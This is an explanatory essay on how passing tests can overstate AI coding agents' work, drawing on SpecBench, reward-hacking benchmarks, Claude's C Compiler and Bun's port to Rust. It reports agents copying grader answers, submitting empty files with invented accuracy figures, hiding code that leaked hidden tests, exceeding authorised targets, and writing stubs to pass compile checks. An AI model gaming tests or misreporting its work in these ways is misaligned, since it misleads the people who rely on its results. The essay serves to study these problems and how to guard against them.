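The larger projects have about nine times as many lines as the smallest ones but almost the same number of visible tests. For the operating system kernel, the agent had 36 tests to guide 110,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that possible interactions between features multiply much faster than the tests of single features. A team that kept adding tests as its software grew might see a smaller increase. The programming language could matter too, since most of the smallest projects are in Python and nearly all of the largest are in C, where memory errors can break unrelated features.

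### Stronger models, longer searches and richer tests

Using a better model helps somewhat. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the difference appeared only on the held-out ones. A team choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one could easily conclude from its own tests that they were equally good.

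No model eliminated the gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the study. Its average gap was roughly 43 to 48 points with each of three search methods. Changing the search method had no consistent effect on the other agents. AIDE, one of the methods, gave Codex its best held-out score but gave OpenCode, an open-source agent, its largest gap.

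Giving agents more time did not reliably help either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps often grew. An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, which they include as an appendix, found a clearer increase. Agents tried to speed up small routines for graphics processors, and the researchers checked whether the new routines also sped up the training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks with a faster routine but no faster training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of those routines may have been real improvements to a part of training too small to affect the overall speed.

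In the same study, the researchers had agents check for signs of reward hacking in their own search whenever the score improved. This reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics routines, but on a set of scheduling and packing problems the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. Self-review therefore doesn't look like a dependable remedy.

The most informative experiment changed the visible tests. If agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test covers them, adding such tests should reduce the gap. The researchers added some, and in a further version made them about as difficult as the held-out tests. On the SQL database, adding tests of combinations cut the gap from 35 points to 9. (The 65-point gap in the earlier table came from one particularly bad database.) On the C compiler, richer tests increased the gap by 25 points, apparently because the agent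 struggled to satisfy more tests at once in code whose parts depend closely on one another. The gap hardly changed on several other projects.

The gap can also shrink because the visible score has fallen, even if the program is no better than before. Someone repeating this experiment on their own software should therefore look at the held-out score as well as the gap. They would also need to keep some tests hidden from the agent, since a held-out test becomes a visible one once the agent can run it.

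### How much of the gap is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, although deliberate exploits were rare. An agent could write a program whose features don't work together, or that mishandles unusual inputs, because the agent stopped once the tests passed or because it couldn't do better.

The comparison between models suggests that inability plays a large part. A weak model may be unable to design the shared code that the database's features need, in which case it will fail the combined tests even if it tries to pass them. Inability could also explain why the gaps in some projects barely changed when the visible tests became richer, since the agents in those projects had a strong incentive to get the combinations right.

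The SQL result suggests the opposite. When the visible tests included combinations, about three quarters of the gap disappeared, so the agents could already do that work, and the specification required it. It seems fair to call this reward hacking, even if nothing in the code was meant to deceive anyone. But with 11 held-out tests, a drop of 26 points is only about three tests, which is a weak basis for estimating how common this kind of neglect is.

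Part of the gap may come from the choice of held-out tests. For the C compiler, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that it rejects invalid programs, whereas the visible tests cover features such as arithmetic, pointers and functions. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would have a gap of about 20 points. Most of the points that Claude's C Compiler, the subject of the next section, lost on the held-out tests were for accepting invalid programs. A C compiler should reject such programs, but one that doesn't is missing a feature rather than failing to combine features that the visible tests covered.

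Hidden tests can also be wrong. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some of its hidden tests required details that nobody could have inferred from the instructions. SpecBench has some protection against this because a finished version of each program passes every test. This shows that the tests are consistent with one another, but they could still check for things the specification doesn't call for.

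Bad software can also have a small gap. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and the half-working compiler had a gap of only 10 points. The safest interpretation is that the gap measures how much the visible tests overstate how well a program works. This is useful to know whatever the cause, but the cause affects what to do next. Better visible tests can help when the cause is neglect. When the agent is unable to do the work, the remedy is a stronger model or a smaller project. When the program relies on a stored table of answers, someone needs to discard it and check the agent's other work.

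### Whether harder tasks lead to more shortcuts

SpecBench can't easily separate difficulty from the opportunity to cheat, because larger projects are harder and also leave more untested. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) kept the available shortcuts the same and made only the honest work harder. The 13 models tested had to do jobs such as searching logs, training a small prediction model or speeding up a program, with shortcuts that an agent might come across while working.

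In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for the identifiers of certain records. The honest method took about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 model listed the files in the task folder, found one containing the grader's precomputed answers, and copied them in two commands. Another task required the agent to train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

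For each task, Thaman also made a hard version, with two to ten times as much data, misleading extra files, and tighter limits on time and memory. The median number of commands in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the hard versions:

| Model | Shortcut rate, standard tasks | Shortcut rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
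| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The samples were small, with 40 task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks per model, so the increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance. But all 13 models moved in the same direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. This is the best evidence here that difficulty itself encourages shortcuts, although the hard versions changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

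Shortcut rates differ far more between models than between standard and hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of the standard tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but o3 took shortcuts in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none. Thaman attributes much of the variation to training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shares its design and initial training with DeepSeek-V3, but its later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's shortcut rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

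Many of these shortcuts were easy to block. Moving the grader's files out of reach, protecting the checking scripts and verifying each step cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. These measures would not have improved the SQL database, because the agent that wrote it didn't need access to anything forbidden.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, states in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on software tasks that take human experts more than eight hours. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids, so an honest but incomplete program wouldn't qualify.

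That percentage is a share of successes, so it could be high on long tasks even if agents were no more inclined to cheat on them. Suppose agents cheat their way to a pass in 2% of runs, however hard the task is. Cheating would account for about 2% of successes on easy tasks if agents honestly solve 80% of them, but 17% on hard tasks if they honestly solve only 10%. The share of successes is still the relevant number for someone deciding whether to trust a passing result, and it is a good reason to be more suspicious when an agent appears to have succeeded at a very difficult task.

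Two studies of newer models also link shortcuts to difficulty. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put the solutions and tests for 89 programming tasks in a folder that agents could open, and recorded every access. Agents opened these files more often on tasks that took models longer to solve, even when the instructions warned them to avoid unintended solutions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that models' attempts to look up a known fix clustered on the hardest of 20 tasks.

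Besides difficulty, how much of the scoring an agent can see also seems to affect how often it cheats. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the second set because it could read the whole scoring program.

### Newer models

SpecBench's main agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which their makers have since replaced with stronger models. If gaps shrink as models improve, SpecBench's figures may already be too pessimistic. Other tests, run on newer models, have produced conflicting results.

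Some of the conflict comes from differences between the tests. Roth and colleagues gave the same four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two other tests of reward hacking. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and a model can pass only by violating it, they did so in 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, which a later section covers, they cheated in at most 2%. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the rate across seven agents was 57.1%. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the test.

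Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that a newer Claude model relied much more on shortcuts than an older one. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are real bugs from public projects, so agents can often find the published fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor's researchers reran the benchmark after blocking most internet access and removing the projects' later history. The score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point, while that of Opus 4.8 fell by 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7 points. GPT models generally had smaller drops. Some of the decline could come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation, but an AI auditor that read the records of Opus 4.8's work judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes.

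In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps, but here a stronger model has one of the largest. The results are compatible because the two gaps measure different things. A more capable model is better at making features work together and also at finding an answer that someone has left where the model can access it.

For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in cybersecurity tasks. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but the more capable models didn't do so consistently more or less often. AISI concluded that the details of training, and not only a model's ability, strongly affect how often it cheats, which agrees with the contrast between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

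Cheating can greatly distort a measurement of a model's ability. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR usually summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either number reliable.

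Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, appears to behave much better. When OpenAI gave the two models difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond the target it was authorised to work on in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI was testing its own models, however, and the tests cover only whether agents exceed their authority or otherwise misbehave. An agent that follows every rule can still deliver a database that can't group the tables it has joined.

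## Claude's C Compiler: 100,000 lines supervised through tests

Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a program that a person supervised almost entirely through tests, and several outsiders have since examined it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, the researcher who ran the project, explains how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, with no internet access, wrote it in the programming language Rust. They produced about 100,000 lines in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL.

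Carlini wanted to find the limits of what the model could do, not to make a product. The README for Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler* advises against using the code because nobody has validated it for correctness.

### What Carlini did instead of reading the code

Each agent worked in a loop. When one session ended, another began with no memory of it, so the agents left progress notes for the next session. They chose their own tasks and claimed each one by adding a small file to the shared repository, which stopped two agents from doing the same work. A few had permanent roles, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design as an experienced Rust programmer might.

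Carlini put most effort into the tests, because agents that work towards a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite, and wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler. Carlini also watched for mistakes the agents were making and designed further tests to catch them.

The agents tended to spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same random sample, which let it tell whether its latest change had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they would cover the whole suite.

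Near the end of the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones. Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules to block changes that broke existing code, but such rules don't help an agent find a change that works. Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability.

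### Using GCC to find a faulty file

Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. This division of labour failed on the Linux kernel because compiling it is a single enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini's solution was to use GCC as an oracle, a trusted source of right answers. GCC already compiles Linux correctly, and a kernel can combine files from both compilers. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's C Compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files that Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again.

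Suppose the new compiler handles eight files, A to H, and makes a mistake in F. Halving the list of suspects each time finds the mistake in four builds:

| Build | Files compiled by Claude's C Compiler | Does the kernel work? | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | No | A to H |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | Yes | E, F, G, H |
| 3 | E, F | No | E, F |
| 4 | E | Yes | F |

The number of builds needed to find a faulty file grows slowly with the number of files. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026), an independent attempt to build the kernel, counted 2,844 C files in a standard configuration. Finding one faulty file among them would take at most 12 builds after the first failure.

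That calculation assumes a single fault. When many files are faulty, the kernel always fails if the new compiler builds all of the files or either half of them. Using the new compiler on only a small random set of files avoids this problem. If 20 of the 2,844 files were faulty, a random set of 100 would contain no faulty file about half the time and exactly one a little over a third of the time. Agents working on different sets would soon have different bugs to fix.

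Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Halving the set of files can miss such a pair, because both halves work when each contains only one of the two files. Carlini used delta debugging to find these pairs. This method removes different parts of a failing set in turn and keeps the smallest set that still fails.

A working kernel shows only that the compiled files did what that run required, and most new software has no equivalent of GCC, a trusted program that already does the same job. Carlini and colleagues later worked on this harder problem in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Logic bugs violate a program's unwritten rules, usually without causing a failure that automated tools can detect. The team tried four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

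### The step that GCC does for the compiler

An x86 processor, the type in most desktop computers, starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux needs a small piece of code to get out of it. Linux limits that code to 32 kilobytes. Claude's C Compiler could produce correct 16-bit code, but the result took up more than 60 kilobytes. The agents never managed to shrink it enough, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats here". The two other processor families, ARM and RISC-V, don't need the workaround.

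Carlini had asked for a compiler written from scratch, with no dependencies, that could compile Linux. On x86, the compiler passes the obvious test of producing a kernel that starts, but it doesn't fully meet that request. This fits the definition of reward hacking. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose 20 long programming tasks include writing a C compiler in Rust, similarly treats handing work to a forbidden reference program as a shortcut. Agents tried some kind of shortcut in at least 13.8% of 1,300 runs, most often on tasks that involved rebuilding existing software.

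Still, calling GCC is very different from using a table of stored answers. It works for any 16-bit code, not only for the tests, and anyone with GCC installed gets a kernel that starts. Carlini also disclosed the workaround, so readers of the account know to credit the agents with the rest of the x86 kernel but not with its start-up code. The workaround therefore seems to be a mild case of reward hacking in the sense used here. Reward hacking undermines oversight mainly by making people trust a result more than they should, and disclosure largely prevents that.

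Anthropic's README mentions GCC's role in 16-bit code only among the build options and omits it from the list of known limitations. Near the top, the README says that the compiler has no compiler-specific dependencies, and further down that it can build the Linux kernel. For an x86 kernel that boots, the two claims appear to conflict. Claude wrote the whole file except for one paragraph, in which a human warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

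### What experts and users found

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, looked through the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) describes a competent textbook design, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. The agents had divided the compiler into the usual parts and documented them well.

Lattner thought several of the mistakes suggested that the code was written to pass tests. The part that improves the compiled program rereads its own text output, whereas compilers normally use an internal representation designed for the purpose. The parser, which works out the structure of the source code, recovers poorly from errors. Lattner was most concerned that the compiler doesn't seem to read the system's header files, which describe the standard functions that C programs can call. Instead, the parts that its tests need are written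 into the compiler itself. Lattner concluded that the compiler would not work well on programs far beyond its test suite.

Users had already found a problem within hours of the release. According to harshanu.space, the README's example, a program that prints a greeting, didn't compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux because the compiler was looking for two standard header files in the wrong places. None of the tests had caught this, probably because the agents' machines were set up differently.

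Another compiler expert spent a few hours reading the code and tested the compiler on unusual programs from a book about C. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that the compiler handled many obscure features correctly but failed to reject many invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. The code also included an optimisation that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but the compiled programs showed no sign of it in a few tests. Like the stubs described earlier, this code had the right name and place but apparently no effect. Tests that compare only a program's output cannot reveal this, because the output is the same with or without the optimisation.

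A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour covers only one or two percent of the compiler in a few hours. Both experts still found important weaknesses, presumably because they knew where compilers usually go wrong. Neither could tell from reading alone how often the compiler would produce a wrong program.

In Harshanu.space's attempt to build the kernel, the compiler processed all 2,844 files without reporting an error, but linking them into a finished kernel failed with about 40,000 errors. This doesn't contradict Carlini's successful build, since the version or settings may have been different, but it shows that his result was hard to reproduce.

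The same tester used Claude's compiler to build SQLite, a small database. The resulting database answered every query correctly, but a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with the version GCC compiled without optimisation took more than two hours. One query accounted for about 98% of that time, while adding 100,000 rows took only 1.7 times as long as with GCC. Carlini had acknowledged that the compiler's programs were less efficient than GCC's unoptimised ones, but few readers would have expected a difference this large.

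### Testing the compiler on random programs

Fuzzing means running software on many generated inputs to find failures. For a compiler, each input is a program. The most troublesome failure is a miscompilation, in which the compiler reports no error but produces a program that does the wrong thing. To detect one, a tester has to know what the program should do.

Regehr (2026), whose research group created the fuzzing tools Csmith and YARPGen, used both to test Claude's C Compiler. The tools generate random C programs that print a result. YARPGen can predict the right result because it effectively runs each program as it writes it. Csmith can't, so people use it for differential testing, which means compiling the same program with two compilers and comparing the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, but the test misses any mistake that both compilers make in the same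 way.

Results on the project's GitHub page had already shown that the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr began running YARPGen repeatedly to find out what was wrong. Whenever a program failed, another tool cut it down to a few lines that still triggered the bug. One reduced program did little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3 and print the answer.

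Regehr then asked Codex to fix each bug and add a test for it, giving it only the reduced program and access to GCC and LLVM for comparison. According to Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 bugs it fixed came from mishandling the size of a number or whether it could be negative. For example, the number in the division above is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so a compiler that treats it as one will read it as negative. Regehr compared these bugs to the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully and said they would not appear in a serious compiler.

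After the 11 fixes, Regehr tested the compiler overnight on about 200,000 programs generated by YARPGen and found no miscompilations. He also found none with about 200,000 programs from Csmith. At the original failure rates, about 10,000 of the YARPGen programs and 28,000 of the Csmith programs would have failed. Regehr had used only YARPGen to find the bugs, so Csmith served as a held-out test and showed that Codex had not merely fitted the compiler to YARPGen's programs.

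Regehr concluded that the compiler was not irreparably fitted to its original tests. Agents that had worked towards a fixed set of tests for two weeks could easily have produced a design that had to be thrown away. The table of stored answers in the previous section, for instance, would have failed on every random program, and no small set of fixes could have turned it into a compiler.

Lattner's pessimism and Regehr's result are compatible. Random programs of this kind mostly test arithmetic, data structures and the order in which code runs, and make little use of the header files that worried Lattner most. Regehr, too, had no doubt that the compiler contained more bugs that Csmith and YARPGen could not find.

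How much a clean run proves depends on the number of tests, which a later section covers, and on what they contain. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) describe how Csmith eventually seemed to run out of bugs to find in GCC and LLVM, after which other methods found many more. They explain that such a tool stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler, even when those parts are full of bugs.

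Regehr did not read the repairs closely and knew only that they appeared to work. One reduced program relied on behaviour that C leaves undefined, so it had no correct output, and Codex went badly wrong trying to fix it. Regehr noticed and discarded that work.

### Programs that the compiler should have rejected

Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench's C compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, which its agents had written without seeing the benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap was 55 points for the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested on the same task.

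The held-out tests consist of three groups:

| Held-out tests | Number | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of features | 88 | Valid programs that use several features at once |
| Tests from the GCC torture suite | 150 | Valid programs, from a suite used to develop the compiler |
| Error detection | 61 | Whether the compiler rejects invalid programs |

Most of the points the compiler lost were for accepting invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues report that it passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs. But it accepted a program that passed three numbers to a function that takes two, and another that stored a piece of text in a variable meant for a number. Programmers depend on a compiler to catch such mistakes before the program runs. The overall score implies that it failed about 50 tests, and at least 43 of those must have been in the error-detection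 group, or 70% of that group.

Carlini's tests could easily miss this weakness. A suite of working programs checks that the compiler accepts each one and translates it correctly, so a compiler that never rejects anything can still pass every test.

The 83.3% overstates how well the compiler handles unfamiliar tests, because half of the held-out tests come from the GCC torture suite, which the agents had already used to develop the compiler. Zhao and colleagues say the compiler passes that whole suite. If so, it passed only 99 of the other 149 tests, or about 66%, and its gap on those is about 31 points, roughly twice the published figure. Neither gap is a good measure of how well the compiler handles valid programs, because both depend mainly on how many error-detection tests the researchers included.

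Each outside check exposed faults that the others missed or could not detect. Csmith and YARPGen generate only valid programs, so even millions of their tests would not have shown that the compiler accepts invalid ones. SpecBench's fixed set of valid programs gave little sign of the arithmetic mistakes that caused one in seven Csmith programs to fail. Neither method measures speed, and the SQLite benchmark would not have exposed the missing error messages. The findings overlap a little, since Shape of Code had reported the missing error checks three months before Zhao and colleagues published their results. But Shape of Code found them by deliberately trying invalid programs, which neither fuzzing tool does.

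Zhao and colleagues count 186,000 lines in the compiler, compared with Carlini's 100,000 and the 106,000 that Shape of Code reported in late February. The agents kept adding code after the release, which may explain some of the difference, and the sources may also have counted tests or comments differently. At 400 lines an hour, reading the extra 86,000 lines once would take another 215 hours.

The sources also disagree about how closely anyone supervised the work, which affects how to interpret the SpecBench result. Zhao and colleagues describe "continuous human supervision" and conclude that even careful human guidance leaves a gap. But Carlini says that the agents worked without active human intervention, and according to the human-written paragraph in the README, the person wrote tests but never helped with debugging or commented on code quality. Carlini's account is probably more reliable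 because it is first-hand. The missing error checks are therefore evidence about the limits of supervising agents through tests, but they are little evidence of what a person who regularly read and criticised the code would have caught.

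## Bun's move to Rust: a million lines merged on tests and AI review

Three months after the release of Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic advised people not to use, agents rewrote Bun, a program that many people depend on. Bun is a runtime that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The merge added 1,009,272 lines.

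Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic also sells Claude Fable 5, the model that did much of the move to Rust, and Sumner used it before its release. Most of what outsiders know about how the move was done therefore comes from people with an interest in its success, although the code is public and critics have examined it.

Sumner wanted to get rid of memory bugs. A program has to return, or "free", any memory it takes from the computer exactly once. Zig leaves most of this to the programmer, and Bun repeatedly used memory after freeing it, freed it twice or never freed it. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects ordinary code that makes the first two mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would need a year to port it by hand. Claude's work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

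### Tests that did not depend on Zig

Bun's tests are programs in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and Bun runs them. A simple one might look like this:

```typescript
test("reads a settings file", () => {
  expect(Bun.TOML.parse("port = 8080")).toEqual({ port: 8080 });
});
```

The test gives Bun a line in TOML, a format for settings files, and checks the result. It doesn't refer to Zig, so it works unchanged on a Rust version. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million such checks.

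Tests written in Zig would have called functions inside the old program, so someone would have had to translate them too. An agent could easily weaken a test while translating it. In a guide to such migrations, Anthropic (2026) recommends having adversarial reviewers look for weakened tests. It also recommends running the suite on the original program, which should pass, and on deliberately broken code, which should fail.

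### From a porting guide to a working program

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory. Two other agents challenged each proposed answer before it went into a shared table, and Sumner read over the results.

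The next step was a trial on 3 of the 1,448 Zig files. According to Anthropic, one agent translated them by following the guide, another translated them as an experienced Rust engineer would, and a third compared the results and wrote new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the project.

Within about two minutes of starting the full translation, agents were disrupting one another's unsaved work in the shared repository, so Sumner had Claude forbid the commands responsible. After that, about 64 agents worked at once, writing up to 1,300 lines a minute. One agent wrote each piece, at least two reviewed it, and another applied their corrections.

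None of this code worked yet. Compiling Rust is slow, so the agents had translated everything without checking whether it compiled. They later found about 16,000 compiler errors, which they grouped by file and used as a work list. Once the program started, they did the same with the failing tests. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On May 14, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that the team checked, and Sumner merged the code.

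When a mistake recurred, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. This is the only practical way for one person to correct thousands of files, but it works only for mistakes that somebody notices.

### Reviewers that saw only the diff

In adversarial review, the reviewer's job is to find reasons the code is wrong. Sumner gave this job to separate instances of Claude, each with its own context window (the text a model can take into account). They saw the diff but not the writing agent's reasoning, so a confident explanation could not sway them. In the trial, they also compared each Rust file with its Zig original.

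One of the bugs they caught involved a pipe, a channel through which Bun reads the output of another program that it has started. Closing the pipe went wrong in four steps:

1. Bun asks libuv, a library written in C, to close the pipe, and gives it the address of the pipe's memory.
2. libuv does not finish immediately. It keeps the address for later.
3. The Rust code that was handling the pipe ends, so Rust automatically frees the memory.
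4. libuv returns to the address, which may now hold something else. It then calls a Bun function that frees the same memory again.

Either mistake in the last step can crash the program or corrupt its data. The code compiled and looked plausible. Automatic freeing was one of the main reasons for choosing Rust, but here it caused the bug. In Zig, the memory would have stayed allocated until the Bun function freed it. The fix stopped Rust from freeing this memory automatically.

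A person reviewing quickly could easily have missed this, so the example shows that AI reviewers can find subtle faults. It doesn't show how often they do, because Sumner describes three bugs out of "many" and doesn't say how many the reviewers missed or how many of their objections were wrong. Liu (2026) objects that Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, so no human had read all of it. Separate contexts keep a reviewer from inheriting the author's argument, but two copies of a model may still share a misunderstanding of Rust.

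### Stubs and changed tests

Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile. Some replaced functions containing errors with stubs, which compile because they contain almost no code. This was reward hacking in the sense used here, since it satisfied the check without translating the code. The agents also began writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds.

Sumner responded by telling the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify a workaround, and to have the code fixed. He reports that the stubs and workarounds stopped within a few hours. The reviewers had apparently been letting them through, even though their instructions were to find faults. An agent can easily evade the rule, however, by keeping the workaround and leaving out the comment.

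Hacker News user xiphias2 accused the project of solving its test failures by changing the tests, and heise's *AI Porting* reported similar complaints on GitHub. Sumner, posting as Jarred, replied that the merge had changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141. He said that nobody had deleted a test file, skipped an existing test or removed a check from one, and that most of the added lines were new tests.

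One altered test shows why the numbers alone aren't conclusive. It gave Bun a TOML file with tables nested 25,000 deep and checked that Bun reported an error instead of crashing. The Rust version uses less memory for each level of nesting, so it read the whole file without an error. The team raised the depth to 200,000. In a diff, this looks exactly like an agent changing a test to make it pass. The change seems legitimate because the new test still checks that Bun reports an error when the nesting is too deep, and the lower memory use explains why the old depth no longer worked.

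The merge also added five tests to track known bugs in the port, but the suite skips them or marks them as unfinished. So the claim that "100% of the test suite passed" was true even though the team knew of unfixed bugs.

### What Sumner read

Sumner says he read the porting guide, monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and checked that the reviewers were catching differences between the Zig and Rust code. He also read "a lot of the code" with the two versions side by side. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried a number of commands.

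Sumner doesn't say how many lines he read, but it can't have been most of them. Reading a million lines at 400 an hour takes 2,500 hours, and eleven days contain 264, so even without sleeping he could have read only about a tenth. Comparing a close translation with its original may be quicker than reading unfamiliar code, and Sumner had written much of the original. He probably also learned more from the parts he did read than anyone else would have.

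### Nineteen regressions

A regression is a fault in something that used to work. By July 8, the team knew of 19 that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four:

| What the code handles | Zig version | Rust version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a web page while someone edits its code | Always runs a step inside a check | Leaves out the check, and the step with it, in released versions | Updates fail in some projects |
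| Text with an odd number of bytes in a two-byte format | Ignores the last byte | Treats it as a fatal error | Bun crashes |
| Storing long file names | Has room for 8.4 million | Has room for 270,272 | Bun crashes on some large projects |
| Colouring text in the terminal | Processes colour codes before inserting names | Processes them afterwards | An extra "r" appears after package names |

Sumner writes that most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In the first row, for example, the Zig and Rust lines are nearly identical, but Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the released version. Reading the two files side by side is a poor way to find such a fault, because the reader would have to know in advance that the similar-looking code behaves differently.

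The file-name limit is closer to a stub. An agent had written 64 where the Zig code used a much larger number, and had added a comment describing it as a stand-in until a later phase. The placeholder got past the reviewers, the tests and Sumner, though a text search for such comments might have found it. The smaller limit exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code, but Rust limited the damage by stopping the program where the old version on Mac and Linux would have written outside its memory.

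The agents could run every test in the suite while they worked, so all the tests were visible. Real use served as the held-out test. The count of 19 may be too low because it covers the period before the first stable release, when only people who chose the preview version or used a product built on it could run into problems.

The team added other checks after the merge. The changelog *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026) records fixes for 36 security issues two days later, some of which Bun may have inherited from the Zig version. By July, Anthropic's security tool had completed 11 rounds of review. The team had also begun fuzzing all of Bun's parsers around the clock, which had led to about 15 pull requests after 100 billion runs. Claude writes these fixes, and people review them.

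### Unsafe code and a failed memory check

Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe`, which allows operations that the compiler can't check. Bun needs some unsafe code to work with libraries written in C and C++. In July, about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines of Rust were in unsafe blocks, and 78% of the blocks were a single line long. *slopcoding at 90k github stars* compares the port with Deno, another JavaScript runtime that uses Rust. Its figures imply about 13 unsafe blocks per thousand lines for Bun at the time of the merge and 7 for Deno.

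That is only 3 or 4% of the code, but it can affect the rest. Within two days of the merge, someone reported on GitHub that Bun failed basic checks in Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and looks for forbidden uses of memory. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the example. A program stores some text and gives its address to a Bun component called `PathString`. If the program frees the text and then retrieves it through `PathString`, it gets a reference to the freed memory. The Rust compiler should prevent this in code not marked `unsafe`, but an unsafe block inside `PathString` hid the connection between the reference and the text.

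The report proved that Bun's code could be misused in this way, but not that Bun itself ever did so. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the fix proposed at the time was to mark the function as unsafe, which warns programmers to take care when calling it but doesn't prevent the mistake.

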